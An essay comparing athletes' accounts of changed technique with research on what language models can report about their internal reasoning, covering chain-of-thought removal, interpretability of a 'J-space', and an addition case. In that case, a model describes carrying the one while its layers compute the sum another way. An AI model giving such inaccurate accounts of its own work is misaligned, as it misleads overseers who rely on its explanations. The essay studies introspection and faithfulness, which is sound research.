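Each programme combined so many methods that nobody can tell how much the contrast contributed. The javelin thrower may also have benefited from healing and returning confidence. Coaches also have more reason to write up a success than a failure, which is why Carson and Collins call for reports of both.

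Vecchione and colleagues (2021) knew of only four studies that had more than 30 athletes, comparison groups over several sessions and a later test of whether the change had lasted. Those later tests all came within a month, and no study had tested whether a method worked in competition. The evidence that changes last and survive competition therefore comes from individual cases.

### Where the new description comes from

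The best record of how an athlete learned to describe a changed movement is *A case study of technical change and rehabilitation* (Carson, Collins and Jones, 2014), which is about a weightlifter, J. He tore an elbow ligament during a snatch, in which the lifter raises the bar from the floor to above the head in one movement. He had ten weeks to prepare for the Commonwealth Games. He had known about a fault in his technique for some time, and his coaches had tried to correct it, but being able to name the fault had not enabled him to change it.

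J started again with a broomstick. The coaches moved it to different positions above his head while he described how each one felt, and he chose his own cues to tell them apart. Later he alternated correct and faulty lifts with a light bar. He associated the faulty lift with "increased tension in the chest" and the correct one with "weight on the balls of my feet."

The weightlifter also watched film of the injury, and the team explained what his joint angles meant. The coaches then checked whether his cues were technically sound before he used them to imagine the lift. By the end, he was lifting heavy weights in front of selectors while teammates teased him. He completed all three snatches at the Games. Two years later, he set a personal best, and measurements of his shoulder and elbow showed that he had kept the new technique.

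The correct lifting technique was new to J, so he was not recovering an old rule for it. He and the team built a description from what he felt, what they saw on film and what the coaches knew. Some of this information he could not have had before, since nobody can feel a joint angle as a number. His awareness of the faulty lift, however, may have come from learning to report sensations he had always had but never attended to.

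If Anderson is right that stated knowledge survives practice, the javelin thrower could have recovered an old description of the movement. But the thrower could also have regained the movement by feel and rhythm and then described the result, so recovering a movement does not show that someone has recovered the earlier description of it.

To tell whether an athlete has recovered old knowledge of a technique or formed a new description, researchers would need a record of what the athlete could say when the technique last worked, such as a training diary. They could ask the athlete to describe the old technique before showing any film or offering any coaching, then compare the answer with the diary and old recordings. Details that matched both, and that an onlooker could not have guessed, would suggest recovery, while details that appeared only after the athlete had watched the film would suggest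 a new description. Athletes would also have to avoid rereading the diary, because they might relearn what it says.

A further experiment could test whether attention alone is enough to produce a new description of a movement. Two groups would alternate between the old and new movements, one with film and coaching and the other by feel. If the second group could then accurately describe how the movements differed, they must have learned this by attending to them. They might fail, since most of Reed's ball catchers misdescribed their angle of gaze even after attending to it.

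It is also uncertain whether athletes need the conscious stage. Carson and colleagues reject a proposal by Rendell and others that experts could change a technique while keeping it automatic. Their reason is the laboratory finding that distinct movements last better, but none of their case studies includes an athlete who tried the same change without conscious contrast.

### Why a half-changed technique may fail under pressure

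Halfway through a change in technique, the old movement can still return and the new one still needs attention. European Tour golfers and their coaches told Carson and colleagues in 2013 that they were often correcting the same fault almost continuously to keep the old technique from returning. Golfers often reported that even changes they considered successful later failed in competition. These accounts rely on memory, and some golfers may have blamed a technical change for an ordinary bad round.

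An athlete in the middle of a change has just learned to monitor one part of the movement and has new cues for controlling it. Theories of choking suggest that, under pressure, she may apply those cues to a movement that has begun to run automatically. Carson and Collins therefore replace cues about separate parts with one about the rhythm of the whole movement. J succeeded at the Games with detailed cues, but he used them to imagine the lift beforehand, which may be safer than thinking about them during it.

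Researchers could find out which problem is responsible by recording athletes under pressure at several points during a change. If the old movement is returning, the hand or elbow should move back towards its old position. If the athlete is attending too closely, the hand or elbow should stay near its new position, but the movement should become slower or develop pauses. Carson and Collins's measure should also show less variation in the part she is attending to and more in other parts. A coach who saw only the missed shot could not tell whether the athlete needed to work more on the new movement or pay less attention to it.

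## What language models can report of reasoning trained into their weights

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single digit. To choose each token, the model does a calculation in a series of stages called layers. The result depends on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

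A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. It resembles a think-aloud report, but it is also part of how the model computes the answer. A model that writes "48" halfway through a multiplication can use it when choosing later tokens, much as a person uses pencil and paper. The text does not record the steps computed inside the model's layers.

Researchers can train a model to stop writing out its reasoning steps and still reach the right answer. This resembles what practice does to a learner's rules in Anderson's theory. Researchers have a record of every step they taught the model to write and can inspect its layers afterwards, whereas they rarely have a record of what a human expert could say as a beginner.

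### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to write out their working, then gradually removed it. In one of their examples, 12 × 34, long multiplication gives 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The training examples give the digits in reverse because that order is easier for models to predict, so 48 becomes "8 4" and 408 becomes "8 0 4". The table shows what the model learns to write at each stage.

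| Stage | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

Call the problem *x*, the answer *y*, and the tokens of working *z*₁ to *z*ₘ. Training first adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log P(*y*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*)

It is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct working and answer. Once the researchers have removed *s* tokens, the quantity becomes:

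−log P(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*)

When *s* reaches *m*, only the answer counts.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The multiplication results are from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, and the others are from two larger models solving grade-school word problems.

| Task | Writes its working | Never saw any working | Working gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
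| 4-digit multiplication | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5-digit multiplication | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7-digit multiplication | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9-digit multiplication | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Word problems, Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |
| Word problems, Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |

On nine-digit multiplication, the model lost almost no accuracy and answered about 11 times as fast. Results were weaker on the word problems, where Phi-3 gained almost nothing from its earlier training on written-out working.

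Even in multiplication, removing the written steps worked only under some conditions. The researchers normally removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data, and training failed when they removed 16. Of two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, one produced a model that learned nine-digit multiplication without written steps and the other did not. Removing tokens from the end of the steps also gave worse results than removing them from the beginning.

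*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced an earlier method, in which a student model learned to imitate what happened inside a teacher model's layers while the teacher wrote out its working. The student reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit. The paper compares the result to how people jump to the conclusion once they have learned a concept well enough.

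Other researchers dropped all the steps at once. They had Llama 2, a model from 2023, answer each question several times by a slow method, kept the answers that won a majority vote, and trained the model to give those answers directly. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". Before training, it got 30% right when answering directly and 44.5% with the slow method, which here meant rephrasing the question first. After training on the filtered answers, it got 98% right without rephrasing. It can't simply have absorbed the slow method, because it did far better than that method had. The same approach did poorly on grade-school maths problems.

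These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their models are far behind the best current ones. A more recent theoretical successor, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), analyses a simpler task called parity, in which a model decides whether certain digits in a string of 0s and 1s include an odd number of 1s. The written solution combines these digits in pairs. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair has an odd number of 1s, which is written as 1, and the second has an even number, which is written as 0. Combining those two results in the same way gives 1, so the total number of 1s is odd.

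Training removes these steps in batches, one for each level of pairing, so doubling the number of digits adds only one stage. It replaces the removed steps with zeros, whereas Deng and colleagues let the text get shorter. The zeros carry no information, but they give the model extra positions at which to calculate.

### Whether the model still follows the same method

A model that answers correctly without writing out its working may be carrying out the written method internally or using a different one. Deng and colleagues point out that GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in the working for a nine-digit multiplication, so it cannot run those steps one after another while producing a single token. It must do many of them at once, spread them over several tokens, or calculate the answer in another way. They suspect that the model spreads the early steps over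 the whole problem, which would explain why the beginning of the working is easier to remove than the end.

Anderson's merged rules keep the effect of the steps they replace, but training a model to give the right answer does not require it to preserve the method. If the model later recited long multiplication, its account might not describe how it gets the answer, just as the driving instructor's rule about the clutch no longer describes what she does.

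Deng and colleagues measured their models' accuracy and speed but did not test whether the models could describe how they solved problems. GPT-2 Small could hardly have given such a description after long training on strings of digits. The researchers accept that their training method sacrifices readable intermediate steps, and suggest looking for those steps inside the model's layers.

### Carrying the one

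Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a mismatch of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers traced how one of its models added two numbers, such as 36 and 59. One path through the layers estimated the rough size of the answer, and another worked out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens.

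An expert who recites textbook technique does much the same, but nothing suggests that this model ever added by carrying. Its explanation is therefore closer to the ball catchers' theories than to the driving instructor's outdated rule. The explanation also fails Nisbett and Wilson's test, since anyone who had been to school could have given it without seeing inside the model.

Models learn from text, so a model that adds by estimating the size of the sum and looking up the last digit is still likely to say that it carried the one. Accounts of carrying the one are extremely common, while accounts of the other method are rare. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4, for example, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30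 but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

The question may also have been poorly worded. "How did you do that?" can mean "What did you just do?" or "How does one add these numbers?", and carrying the one is a good answer to the second. Ku and colleagues note more generally that a model may have an ability but fail because of how a question is phrased. Shanks and St. John's demand for a sensitive question applies here too.

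A person might be no better than a model at explaining a sum they do in a single step. Adding 36 and 59 may be a single step for a model, as adding 3 and 4 is for most people, in which case the model would have no intermediate result to report.

### Reports that were partly right

Models can sometimes describe their own processing, unlike in the addition example. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained two models on examples of choices, such as between flats or loans, that followed randomly generated preferences. One preference might give quiet surroundings twice as much weight as natural light. The models could then report, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to each feature.

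Because the weights were random, general knowledge about flats would not have helped an outsider guess them. The reports are therefore better evidence of access than an explanation of carrying the one. They also show that a model can sometimes state something it learned only by example, which the catchers could not do. But a model might get the right answer by working out what it would choose in a few imagined cases, much as a typist mimes a keystroke to find a letter, without observing its own decision process.

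Further training on accurate reports made the models better at describing their choices, including choices they had not been trained to make or explain. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on correct explanations taken from measurements of the model's internals, such as which parts of a text had influenced an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Nisbett and Wilson also compared insiders' explanations with outsiders', but here the outsider had the same training and the insider had an advantage.

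A language model can be trained to give explanations of its calculations that match researchers' measurements of them. If a measurement misses part of a calculation, an explanation that is accurate by this standard will miss it too.

### Finding the concepts a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude models for information in a form the models could report, whether or not anyone asked them to.

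Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change inside a layer would affect the words a model goes on to produce. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word is:

scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at some point in a layer, and *J* is the average effect that changing those numbers has on the final layer, at that point in the text or later. *W* converts the final layer into a score for every token. Because the researchers averaged *J* over a thousand texts, a high score for "spider" means the numbers tend to make the model ready to output "spider", even if it never does in this case. The researchers use "J-space" for the part of the model's internal activity that consists of a small number of these word-linked patterns.

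In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They then split the internal patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the inside part made up only about 6 or 7% of the pattern.

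The J-space also contains some of the steps in silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote "spider", but the lens showed the word. Replacing it with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap produced the intended answer in 70% of 50 similar questions.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Ericsson and Simon would expect a person to be able to report intermediate results like 21 and 42. If the addition example applies to this model too, it might correctly report those two numbers but wrongly describe how it had added 4 and 17.

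Gurnee and colleagues' evidence is weaker for numbers than for other concepts. When they swapped one number word for another, later calculations often did not use the new number. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a form the lens does not detect. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

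### Using a count without stating it

The clearest parallel with automatic skill comes from a test of line length. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue a passage in the same format, the model had to track roughly how many characters fit on a line. It did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

When the researchers instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 points in one passage, and the model answered "46." Changing numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties made it answer "65." When they asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F" before the change and "S" after it. But the change did not affect where the model broke the lines. The pattern held across 11 passages.

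The model resembles a driver who changes gear without thinking about the clutch but can describe what her foot does when asked. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same information to break lines and to answer questions about the character count, but that this information enters the J-space only when the model needs it for a report or a further calculation. The model might instead have recounted the characters by a separate process when it read the question, in which case a correct answer would not be evidence about the information it uses to break lines.

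The change did not affect line breaks, but this result is also less informative than it looks. The researchers could only exchange patterns that were present, and the lens found no numbers while the model was continuing the passage.

A similar experiment with languages avoids this problem. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it did not rely on the reportable pattern to write, even though the pattern was present.

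Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) attributes this result to practice, since the model has continued enormous amounts of text. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment does not compare a task before and after practice, so writing Spanish may never have depended on the J-space, just as native speakers may never have known their grammar as rules. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining an automatic process in a model as one that does not need the J-space, and say that this only partly matches human automaticity.

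They also tested what the model could do without its J-space by repeatedly removing the ten strongest patterns. It could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero at the strongest setting. Removing the patterns hurt its grade-school maths much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, so written steps seem to do some of what the J-space would otherwise have to do.

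When Deng's method trains a model to stop writing out its intermediate results, those results could move into the J-space, where the model could report them, or into the much larger part of its activity that it cannot put into words. Nobody can tell which from the model's answers alone.

In an early outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discussed the work while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in response to their queries. Their commentary is not an independent replication, but Anthropic has released code that lets others try the method on models with public weights.

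### When writing out the reasoning makes answers worse

If people recognise a face less well after describing it, a model might also do worse when it has to put its reasoning into words. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this on tasks that people do worse when they think in words. Writing out their reasoning made models less accurate on some of these tasks, including judging whether strings of letters follow an artificial grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. On the others, it did no harm or even helped.

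The mixed result makes sense if reasoning aloud hurts people's performance for different reasons on different tasks. A person who reasons aloud about a choice with many features may run out of working memory, but a model can look back at everything it has written. With an artificial grammar, people and models may both go wrong because they find a rule that is easy to state and rely on it instead of on how familiar a string looks, which is a better guide.

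Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same idea applies to stereotypes. They reasoned that a model learns stereotypes from words that often occur together, much as it learns a grammar from strings of letters. If written reasoning disrupts that kind of knowledge, it should reduce the bias.

They gave models a list of words about careers and families, for example, and had them attach a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" to each. The score was:

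bias = share of career words given to men + share of family words given to women − 1

A model scores 1 if it assigns every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, and about 0 if its assignments are unrelated to the stereotype. The table shows average scores over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, each run 50 times.

| Model family | Answered directly | Reasoned first |
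|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in two families and hardly affected it in the others. The GPT comparison used two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference between them. The Claude comparison is better evidence because it used one model with its reasoning switched on or off.

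A second experiment used words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear with positive or negative words. "Cause", for instance, often comes before "damage" or "illness", and "restore" before "peace" or "health". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, which counts against the idea that it disrupts learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones conclude that the effect is specific to social bias.

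The most likely explanation is that writing out its reasoning lets a model recognise a stereotype and respond as its developer trained it to. This would fit the finding that reasoning made the most difference for a notorious stereotype linking race and guilt, and the least for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other meanings.

The two studies show that a model may reach a different answer if it writes before answering. If it does, the writing cannot faithfully describe how the model would have answered without writing. Neither study tests whether models can describe how they normally answer.

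### Where the comparison with people fails

A child learning to add hears "carry the one" and then practises carrying, so for a while the words guide the sum. A language model is trained on millions of sums and millions of explanations of sums, but nothing requires it to use the explanations when it adds. The addition example therefore can't show that practice took away the model's access to its method, because the stated method and the working method may have been separate from the start. Deng's models are a better parallel because the researchers know that these models once produced answers by writing the steps.

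Researchers can also train a model's reports directly, as Li and colleagues did. Coaches and interviewers influence how people describe themselves too, but they cannot correct thousands of descriptions against a measurement of what happened inside the person's head. A model's accurate report may therefore be a product of this training, and an inaccurate one may only mean that the model hasn't had it.

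Training a model's reports can also change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted a model partway through tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it only on its answers. It later behaved better on similar tasks without interruptions. After training, words related to those answers, such as "honest", appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. So training a model to describe a method might also lead it to adopt that method, and the description would become true only after training.

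Researchers can change a model's calculation while it is running, which is the greatest practical difference from studying a driver. While they can remove a cue such as the engine sound for a driver, they can replace "spider" with "ant" partway through a model's calculation and see whether the answer changes. They can also save a copy of the model at every stage of training and ask each copy the same question, without one answer affecting the next. This isn't possible with a driver, because describing a gear change once can affect later descriptions.

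Not everyone can use this advantage. Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many leading models do not release the weights, so outsiders can study only how those models behave.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether a model loses verbal access to a method by teaching it to write out the steps, then training it to answer without writing them. They could then ask the model how it gets its answers and compare its description with what its layers compute.

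The method must be one that the model could not guess from its general knowledge. Suppose researchers teach two copies of a model to multiply in different ways, using worked examples only. For 12 × 34, the first copy writes:

12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, 48 + 360 = 408

The second writes:

10 × 34 = 340, 2 × 34 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408

Both methods give the same answers, so the answers don't reveal which one a copy learned. The researchers then gradually remove the working from the training examples, as Deng and colleagues did, but include ordinary conversation in the training so that the models can still answer questions. At each stage, they ask a saved copy to describe its method, to choose between the two descriptions, and to give the intermediate results for a new problem. They ask the same questions of a third copy, trained only on problems and answers, to measure how well a model can guess.

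The researchers also look for the intermediate results in the layers. If the second copy still uses its method, they should find something corresponding to 68, and changing it to 78 should change the answer to 418. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

| What the layers do | What the model says | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the taught method | The taught method | It can still state its method |
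| Follow the taught method | Another method, or none | It has lost verbal access |
| Follow another method | The taught method | It remembers the lesson but no longer follows it |
| Follow another method | That other method | It can describe a method nobody taught it |

A correct description could still come from memory of the training examples. To rule this out, researchers could change the second intermediate result from 68 to 78 while the model is calculating, then ask the model what that result was. It should answer 78 if it can report its own calculation and 68 if it is reciting the method. But it could also get 78 by subtracting 340 from the wrong final answer, 418. To check for this, the researchers would show the same wrong answer to an unaltered copy and see whether it also answers 78.

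None of the experiments described above, including those of Gurnee and colleagues, tested whether a model could still report a written method after training had removed the writing. Deng and colleagues taught a written method and trained the writing away, but did not ask the model about the method. Plunkett and colleagues asked for reports, but their models had learned preferences from choices and had no written method to lose. The addition example compares the model's report with the computation in its layers, but the model had not first learned to add by writing out the method it described.

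Choosing a model would be difficult. One as small as GPT-2 Small can learn to do long multiplication without writing out the steps, but it can't usefully discuss how it does so. A much larger model can discuss its methods, but its training data already covers every common way to multiply, so the researchers would probably need to invent a new one.
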